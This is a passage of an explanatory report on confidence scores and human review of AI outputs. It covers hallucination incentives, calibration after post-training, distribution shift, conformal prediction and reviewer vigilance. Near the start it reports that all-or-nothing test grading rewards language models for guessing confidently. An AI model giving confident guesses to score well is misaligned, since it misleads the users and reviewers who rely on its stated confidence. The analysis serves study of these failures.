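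They also estimate how common this is from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. That share indicates how many facts the data missed altogether, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every statement in the data is true.

The second part of the argument is about why later training often doesn't teach the model to say "I don't know". Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it scores better than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use this all-or-nothing grading. Developers choose and tune models by their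 scores on such tests, so they favour models that guess.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article, compares two of the company's models on the factual questions used above. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. O4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it made nearly three times as many errors.

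The proposed remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline, while one that is 80% likely to be right would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. This is Chow's rule with a review cost of 1 − *t*.

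Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests for models should too, and that the question should state the penalty so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. They want the tests developers already compete on to adopt this, because they think separate hallucination tests have little influence while the main tests still reward guessing.

Their 2026 experiment supports the point about incentives. The consistency check lowered the plain accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the check raised the score at every penalty tried for wrong answers. The models were also overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better to decline every question.

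Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a model, so a model that behaves well when given one may not behave well in ordinary use. In confidence-based review, rewards for guessing explain confident errors only if they also distort the model's confidence score. If a model guesses "3 July" and scores the guess 0.05, the guess does no harm because it goes to the review queue.

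### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, seems to distort confidence scores. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

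Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute the change to what each training stage optimises. Suppose that for some type of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which is right in a given case. In pretraining, the model does best by giving A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Reinforcement learning might instead give 1 point per right answer. A model that chooses A with probability *q* then earns 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) on average, which is highest when *q* is 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still wrong 40% of the time. Xie and colleagues argue that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, has a similar effect because it rewards a wider gap between the two.

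This also makes repeated sampling less useful for catching errors. Before reinforcement learning, the model in the example would answer B in four runs out of ten, and the disagreement between runs would show its uncertainty. Afterwards it gives the wrong answer, A, every time.

The damage is less severe for ranking than for calibration. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven tasks and found average calibration errors between 0.11 and 0.26 but average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81. The probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, which makes a workable threshold harder to set, but right answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones.

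### How well current models' confidence finds their errors

In 2026 studies of recent models, the AUROC of stated confidence mostly lies between about 0.55 and 0.85. At 0.80, a model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen wrong answer than in a randomly chosen right one about one time in five. AUROC depends as much on the task as on the model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three sets of results, and 0.81, 0.66 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the first set, measuring confidence by the agreement between ten samples did worse than asking the model, with AUROCs of 0.75 for Sonnet and 0.73 for Gemini.

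Smaller commercial models do worse on mathematics. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) gives AUROCs of 0.64 for GPT-5 mini, 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Even at the limit of their abilities, models can somewhat rank problems by how likely they are to solve them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success and then tried to settle it. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, but their AUROC was 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen success had a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time.

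*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also compared models, testing 15 of them on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which nearly always stated either about 25% or at least 80%, did worst, at 0.367. An organisation that moves to a cheaper model from the same vendor can't assume that the new model's confidence scores will be equally useful.

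Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sánchez also had six leading models search a folder of invented financial documents for answers. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, the models got between 19.5% and 32.5% of answers wrong. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. When that happens, no threshold can separate the errors from the correct answers. The test had only 41 questions, and several of its conclusions depended on how the answers were graded.

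### Training for honest confidence

These weaknesses partly reflect what developers have trained models to do. Other training objectives, such as the Brier score, reward honest confidence scores. If a model is right with probability *p* and states confidence *c*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.40 if it claims certainty and 0.24 if it states 0.6. Combining this penalty with a point for a right answer would reward the model for both accuracy and admitting doubt.

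Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, also favours probabilities that match frequencies. Xie and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model already trained with reinforcement learning. For open-ended tasks, they also trained the model to judge whether its own answers were correct, and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as its confidence score. Across seven tasks, average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Further reinforcement learning and preference optimisation on the same data made confidence less reliable.

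The improvement need not reduce accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct solutions, its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 92.5% to 94.6%. Training on the solutions supplied with the problems lowered it to 83.1%. They also used the improved confidence scores to decide when the model should look up more information. This achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with only 58% of the look-ups.

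*When Words Fall Short* reports a larger gain from a separately trained confidence estimator, which combines a model's written reasoning about its confidence with the model's internal activations. On mathematics, the estimator reached an AUROC of 0.878, while the stated confidence of four commercial models reached at most 0.69. The estimator had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on mathematics questions, some from the same collection as the test.

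Both results come from tasks close to the training material, and Xie and colleagues' gain comes from a small model. Still, they show that training can make a language model's confidence more reliable. This training needs examples with known correct answers. It can teach a model which familiar kinds of question it tends to get wrong, including those where it has learned a falsehood, but it can't cover kinds of case that nobody thought to collect.

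## What happens to confidence scores when the inputs change?

Confidence scores usually become less reliable when inputs differ from those used to train the model and set its threshold. Accuracy drops, but the scores don't drop enough to match, so more errors pass the threshold without review. Reviewers may not notice, because the number of errors reaching them can fall at the same time.

### Kinds of shift

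Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tuned on and the inputs it receives in use. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Suppose suppliers start sending phone photos of their invoices instead of scans. The amount due is still the number printed on the page, but the model's training data included few images with shadows or tilted pages.

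In label shift, some classes become more common and others rarer. Suppose a model sorts invoices into honest and fraudulent, and one warning sign appears on 80% of fraudulent invoices and 10% of honest ones. When 10% of invoices are fraudulent, an invoice without the sign is honest with probability

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.976

and a calibrated model scores it 0.976. If fraud rises to 30%, the probability becomes 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.913. The model still gives 0.976, so the error rate behind that score has risen from 2.4% to 8.7%.

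In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. If the government cuts the tax on a product from 20% to 5%, invoice lines for that product should now get the 5% rate. But the product's description hasn't changed, so the model still applies the 20% rate, as confidently as before.

### A shift that makes the dashboard look better

Suppose a company's model processes 10,000 items a month, and the inputs then change.

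| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Review queue | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Errors in the queue | 400 (20%) | 300 (20%) |
| Errors among accepted outputs | 160 (2%) | 680 (8%) |

The model's errors have risen from 560 to 980, and the share that reaches a reviewer has fallen from 71% to 31%. Even if reviewers correct every error in the queue, the final error rate rises from 1.6% to 6.8%. The company's dashboard shows only the first three rows, because nobody checks the accepted outputs. Coverage has risen from 80% to 85%, reviewers have a quarter less to do, and they find errors at the same rate as before, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the model has improved.

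Experiments have found that a shift in the inputs can either shrink or lengthen the review queue. The queue shrinks when the new items get high confidence scores, which can happen if they resemble something the model already knows. If the shift lowers the scores instead, the queue grows, which at least gives some warning.

### Tests on images and other data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google (2019) ran the first large comparison of how confidence methods perform when the inputs change. They trained classifiers on two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also took a model that predicts clicks on online adverts and replaced a growing share of the categories in its data with random ones.

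The table shows expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect. Each median covers all the distorted versions of a test set, and a quarter of those versions had errors above the upper quartile. The dropout method runs the network many times, with different random parts switched off each time, and averages the results. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts.

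| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Adverts, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired scores | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted data, worked well under mild shift and much less well under severe shift. On the adverts it was worse than leaving the scores unadjusted. Ensembles' confidence scores remained the most reliable on photos, and their high-confidence answers were also more often right. For accepted outputs, that matters more than average calibration. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, but running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one.

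No method worked well on inputs from outside the classes the model was trained on. Ovadia and colleagues trained a classifier on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested it on a mix of DNA from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with confidence scores of 0.9 or higher were correct.

More recent image models have the same weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, nearly all of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial scenes with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and 15% at the heaviest. Almost every model became more overconfident as conditions worsened.

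They also tested whether withholding the least confident 10% of outputs made the rest more accurate. The gain shrank towards zero as the distortion increased, and for a few models it turned negative, meaning the withheld outputs were more accurate than the accepted ones. A human reviewer might not have judged the most heavily distorted cases correctly either, because so little is visible in them. But an organisation relying on the scores would not have known to stop relying on them.

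A model's calibration on clean images barely predicted its calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the models by calibration in each condition. At the middle cloud level, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A company that picks the best-calibrated model from a test on clean data may therefore get one of the worst-calibrated under cloud.

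Ensembles helped less here than in the 2019 study, and for one model they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. This may be because the five members shared one pretrained encoder and differed only in a small final layer, and so made the same mistakes. A final layer based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that represents uncertainty explicitly, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

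Missing evidence may not lower confidence much either. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemini answered questions about videos using a third as many frames, its confidence changed only modestly. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested predictions of death from sepsis on groups of patients left out of training. Withholding the uncertain predictions did not consistently improve performance on the rest.

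### Tests on language models

A threshold tuned on one set of questions can fail on a similar set. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answer short factual questions and judge whether its answers were true. They calibrated the score from these judgments on 500 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and applied it unchanged to another dataset, NQ-Open. They also trained a separate selector on TriviaQA to judge the answers.

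At a threshold of 0.65, fewer than 35% of the accepted answers should be wrong. The counts per 1,000 questions are calculated from the published rates.

| Score | Questions | Accepted per 1,000 | Wrong among accepted | Unseen errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement | TriviaQA | 402 | 23.0% | 92 |
| Model's own judgement | NQ-Open | 212 | 63.2% | 134 |
| Trained selector | TriviaQA | about 410 | 16.2% | 66 |
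| Trained selector | NQ-Open | 147 | 45.7% | 67 |

On the new questions, coverage with the model's own judgement fell by almost half, so more answers would have gone to review. The number of errors that reviewers would not see still rose, because the error rate among accepted answers nearly tripled. The selector did better, accepting far fewer of the new answers and letting through about as many errors as before, but the error rate among the answers it accepted was still well above what the threshold implied. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.787 for the selector and from 0.779 to 0.648 for the model's own judgement.

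The true error rates are lower than these, because the automatic grading rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. A person checked 150 responses and judged 40 of those marked wrong to be right. Terven and colleagues applied these corrections and still could not show that answering NQ-Open questions with the selector was better than declining them all.

Training a model to state its confidence accurately also carries over only partly to other kinds of questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this on mathematics problems, where its calibration error fell to 0.028. The error also fell on unfamiliar questions, but remained higher than on mathematics. It dropped from 0.276 to 0.082 on TriviaQA, from 0.419 to 0.093 on GPQA (multiple-choice questions), and from 0.720 to 0.296 on SimpleQA, a factual test on which the model got only 5% right. On GPQA,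 however, the AUROC was only 0.585, too low to be much use for choosing what to review.

Probes are also sensitive to changes in the inputs. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven datasets and tested them on the others. The probes discriminated less well on new datasets, especially when the type of task also changed. Raw activations gave the best results on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on new data, where results from compact summaries, such as the highest few token probabilities, declined less. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* found that probes transferred reasonably well within a subject but inconsistently between subjects.

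Changing the language also affects confidence scores. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tested probes on languages absent from their training data. They were worst at separating correct from incorrect answers in Japanese, the most distant language tested. Calibration carried over best where the model was about as accurate in the new language as in the training language, probably because a probe partly learns how often the model is right overall.

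### Groups hidden in the average

A calibration figure for all outputs can hide a failure in one group. Suppose the document reader gives 1,000 invoices a confidence score of 0.90. It reads 95% of the 900 domestic invoices correctly but only 45% of the 100 foreign ones. That makes 855 + 45 = 900 correct readings, so the scores are perfectly calibrated even though the model misreads most foreign invoices. If foreign invoices rise to 300 in 1,000, accuracy at that score falls to 80%, even though the model reads each kind of invoice as well as before.

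Raising the threshold can widen such gaps. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets on which models tend to learn shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube and miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

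Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the confidence threshold rose and the models withheld more outputs. On a set of sentence pairs, withholding half the outputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In a test on hair colour in celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. A shortcut can point strongly to the wrong answer for a group, and the model's most confident outputs for that group are then often wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the distribution of scores, raising the threshold lowers accuracy for any group that starts below 50%.

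Later work has looked at whose cases get reviewed. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferral can amplify existing disparities because models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group. Even equal coverage would not guarantee equal accuracy. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that checks on broad groups can miss disparities in small subgroups within them.

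### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model isn't calibrated.

Suppose a company has 99 past invoices whose correct expense categories it knows. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct category. It sorts the results and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.80. For a new invoice, the software lists every category to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20 (1 minus 0.80). If the list has exactly one category, the company can accept it. Otherwise, a clerk decides.

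The guarantee's only assumption about the model or the data is exchangeability, which means that the 99 old cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new invoice's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the list contains the correct category.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all cases. It may not hold for each group, or for the invoices whose list has only one entry. Some conformal methods instead limit the chance that the system releases a wrong answer. Terven and colleagues point out that this differs from limiting the error rate among released answers. If the system releases answers for only 20% of cases, and wrong releases make up at most 5% of all cases, up to a quarter of the released answers could be wrong.

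When the data shift, the conformal guarantee no longer holds, and the loss of coverage (the share of lists that contain the right answer) can range from trivial to nearly total. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. The models learned from data from before February 2020. Lee set the conformal thresholds for 90% coverage using data from February to July 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and tested them on later orders. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by more than 70 on three others.

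The tasks that failed worst relied on transaction numbers, few of which recur from one period to the next. On these tasks, the models' predictions became more certain as they became less accurate. Confidence-based review would therefore send fewer predictions to reviewers, as in the constructed example.

The guarantee can also fail when the inputs stay the same but the organisation changes the model's settings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions. They varied the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, and the numerical precision, which companies often reduce to save memory. When the settings were the same for calibration and use, 90.2% of lists contained the right answer, compared with an average of 63.9% when the settings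 differed.

Halving the temperature turns probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 into about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.20, the second answer drops off the list. The first answer also now passes an ordinary threshold of 0.80, although the model has no new information. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting that might be used and applying the most cautious threshold. This restores the guarantee for those settings but makes the lists longer.

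Replacing or retraining the model can also make its confidence scores less reliable, though a separately trained confidence estimator may still work after modest changes. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), an estimator built for one stage of a model's training kept an AUROC of 0.869 to 0.893 at other stages. It transferred less consistently to some models trained by a different method.

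### Remedies

An alarm that compares new inputs with old ones can signal a need to investigate, but it can't distinguish a harmless change from a disastrous one. Lee tried three standard measures of drift, and all three detected a shift on all eight tasks, but their readings had almost no relation to how much damage the shift did (a correlation of at most 0.19). Such an alarm would also miss pure concept drift, in which the inputs look the same as before.

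An alarm based on the model's own confidence is no better, because confidence often doesn't fall when the inputs change. Lehmann and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's internal representations instead, but they leave open whether this would improve its confidence scores. Lee proposes measuring, before deployment, how heavily a model depends on its most important input. Models that depended heavily on one input tended to fail worse, with a correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks. The check worked much better for gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model used in the main study, than for random forests and neural networks.

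Recalibration needs correct answers for the new inputs. When Lehmann and colleagues applied temperature scaling fitted on clean images, the satellite-trained models' average calibration error under moderate cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403. Reviewers' corrections provide new labels, but only for outputs in the review queue. In the constructed example, the error rate in that queue is 20% both before and after the shift. Recalibration therefore also needs labels for accepted outputs, which means checking some of them at random.

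A small number of labels can be enough. In tests by Srey and colleagues, probes became useful with about 128 to 256 labelled examples, and more examples added little. Recalibration can't restore a ranking that the shift has made unreliable, but it can still lower the scores enough to send most cases to review, which is the safe response if the organisation has enough reviewers.

Retraining might repair the ranking too. In Lee's study it recovered about 19 percentage points of the lost conformal performance, but the result came from a single run and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lee also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its threshold as the correct answers become known. It brought the average back towards the target, but by making the lists longer and much less informative, which leaves fewer cases with a single answer to accept.

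Setting a separate threshold for each group can help when the organisation knows which groups matter. In the invoice example, it could send foreign invoices scored 0.90 to a clerk and still accept domestic invoices with the same score. This requires labels for every group, and a group that makes up 1% of cases would get only about 256 labels from 25,600 random checks unless the organisation sampled it more heavily. Within each group, the scores must also be lower for outputs that are more likely to be wrong. If the most confident outputs are wrong most often, as with the celebrity photos, raising the group's threshold increases the error rate among its accepted outputs.

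Jones and colleagues had more success when they changed the training to minimise the worst group's error rather than the average error. Accuracy became similar across groups, and withholding uncertain outputs then helped the worst group as well. This method also requires knowing the groups in advance, at least in the training data.

Online deferral updates the routing rule continuously. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses for each case between the model and whichever experts are available, then learns from the result. Both the inputs and the experts' reliability can change in any way. They prove that regret, the gap between the system's total losses and those of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight, grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) over *T* cases. The limit on the average gap per case therefore falls tenfold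 when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

The proof assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers stays fixed, but concept drift changes it. The proof also assumes that after each case the system receives feedback on whether the answer it chose was right, including when it chose the model's answer. In confidence-based review, nobody checks the accepted outputs, so the system would lack that feedback for most of its decisions.

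## Does a reviewer's attention decline?

Reviewers can become worse at finding errors, but long sessions seem to matter less than how rare the errors are. In English breast screening, specialists found cancers at the same rate after an hour or two of reading as at the start. But in an American hospital, radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancer was rare, and 12% of the same cancers when it was common. Confidence-based review gives some protection because errors are common in its queue, but that protection weakens as the model improves.

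### Time on task and rarity

People become worse at detecting rare signals as a monitoring task goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Researchers first saw it in wartime radar operators, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem for the Royal Air Force. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small jumps and reported the occasional double jump. Their performance dropped by roughly 10% to 15% after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts.

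The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, however long the person has been working. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Mackworth's signals appeared only briefly, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening tasks the image stays until the person moves on, so people miss targets they had time to find.

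Signal detection theory helps explain this. Suppose a clerk judges how suspicious each invoice looks, on a scale where correct invoices average 0 and wrong ones average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 2 is her sensitivity, and the level above which she queries an invoice is her criterion. Raising her criterion from 1 to 2 increases the share of errors she misses from 16% to 50%, but reduces the share of correct invoices she queries from 16% to 2%. On 1,000 invoices with 20 errors, this cuts her total mistakes from about 159 to 32. The higher criterion therefore makes sense when errors are rare, but it lets ten errors through instead of three.

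In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Small studies tended to find larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

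The shift was also larger in experiments where volunteers learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A reviewer who gets no feedback may therefore be less affected than these volunteers. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and count more things as members of a category as its true members become rarer. A reviewer who did this would start changing outputs that were already right.

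The two effects may partly share a cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on rare and common targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

### Evidence from working screeners

The 30% and 12% figures come from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Half showed cancer, but this raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists in that session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

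The false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. On the clerk's scale, these rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the session, so in normal work the radiologists may have both searched less well and been more reluctant to report a cancer. However, the two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, since the radiologists knew the session was a study and no patient's treatment depended on it.

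Similarly, newly trained airport screeners found a larger share of banned objects in a set of images that contained many, Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The improvement carried over to the next set, where such objects were rare again.

The best evidence on time at work comes from *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women, which 360 specialists had read in normal practice. The data included cancers that appeared within three years of screening, so the researchers could count those the specialists had missed. The share of cancers the specialists found did not change over as many as 200 mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more.

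The specialists did recall fewer women for further tests as a session went on. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th mammogram, and average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In half of the trial, two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same pattern, so differences between the women don't explain it. The specialists seem to have required stronger evidence before recalling a woman, which mainly spared women with minimal signs from unnecessary tests.

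A higher criterion can also reduce detections. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, and detected cancers fell by 5%. How many detections are lost depends on how many real targets look borderline. Most cases in a review queue are borderline, so the loss could be greater there than in either screening programme.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites two studies that suggest the time of day also affects radiologists' performance. In a workshop with 197 radiologists, participants correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The other study compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the versions that senior staff approved. The drafts needed more changes as the day went on and fewer after the midday break, but this recovery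 was smaller late in the week. The amount of rewriting is only a rough guide to diagnostic mistakes.

None of these people were checking an AI model's output, and the English specialists set their own pace and breaks. A reviewer with an hourly quota may tire more.

### What a review queue changes

Reviewers see errors much more often when they are sent the uncertain cases. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, the AI was wrong on about 12% of all sentences but 40% of those in the queue. At that rate, the prevalence effect should be small. Only 7.6% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, so people who check a random sample of accepted outputs are more likely to overlook errors.

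Reviewers can miss rare kinds of error even when errors are common overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, clerks who correct smudged figures all day may still miss the one invoice in a thousand on which a fraudster has changed the bank account number.

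The queue also removes the easy cases. Suppose an ordinary invoice takes a clerk one minute, a difficult one takes four, and 20% are difficult. She can process 300 mixed invoices in an eight-hour day, but only 120 difficult ones. If her manager kept the target at 300, she would have 96 seconds for each invoice that needs four minutes. For comparison, the raters in the fact-checking experiment took about 2.4 minutes per sentence.

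When the model improves, the organisation has to choose between a queue with few errors and a shorter queue that gives clerks less practice. In the first invoice example, the model misread 100 of 1,000 invoices, and the queue of 200 contained 60 errors, or 30%. Suppose a better model misreads only 20, of which 12 reach the queue. If the queue stays at 200, only 6% of its invoices are wrong, and the prevalence effect returns. Shrinking the queue to the 40 least certain invoices would restore the 30% if all 12 errors were among them, but the clerks would see a fifth as many invoices and get much less practice.

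Errors in a queue can already be almost this rare. Of the 37 Spanish answers that GPT-6 Luna deferred in the rheumatology test, at most three were wrong. An AI agent that asks permission mostly for harmless actions would also give its reviewer few errors to catch.

### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but operators lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may in effect be a beginner. Bainbridge also cited Mackworth's finding that people can't watch attentively for long when little happens. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most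 investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Part of her argument may apply less to confidence-based review, since reviewers work on cases all day instead of watching a process that rarely fails. But they lose practice on ordinary cases, and may also lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. The next generation of reviewers may never have handled ordinary cases.

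Evidence of lost skill among professionals is limited. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so another change at the same time may explain the drop.

Experiments can establish cause, but most so far have covered only short periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. They let some participants use OpenAI's GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, those who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems, while the others solved 74%. However, the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the earlier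 problems, and the AI's help kept some weak participants from being excluded, which made the two groups less comparable.

A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone before the help began. The gap shrank to 71% for people with AI against 77% for those without, but remained statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain why those who asked for answers did worse.

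The loss appeared after 10 to 15 minutes, too soon for an established skill to decay, so it probably reflects missed practice and less willingness to make an effort. Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more often after using the AI, though in the second experiment the overall difference could be due to chance. A reviewer who decides difficult cases unaided gets more practice than these participants did, but one who mostly approves the model's drafts may not.

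### Routing that follows the reviewer

If a reviewer's accuracy changes during the day, the routing rule could change with it. Learning to defer compares the person's chance of being right with the model's, and Mou and colleagues let the person's chance vary over time. Suppose the model's highest class probability for an invoice is 0.85, and a clerk's accuracy falls from 95% in the morning to 80% by late afternoon. The invoice would go to the clerk in the morning, but the model would classify it in the late afternoon.

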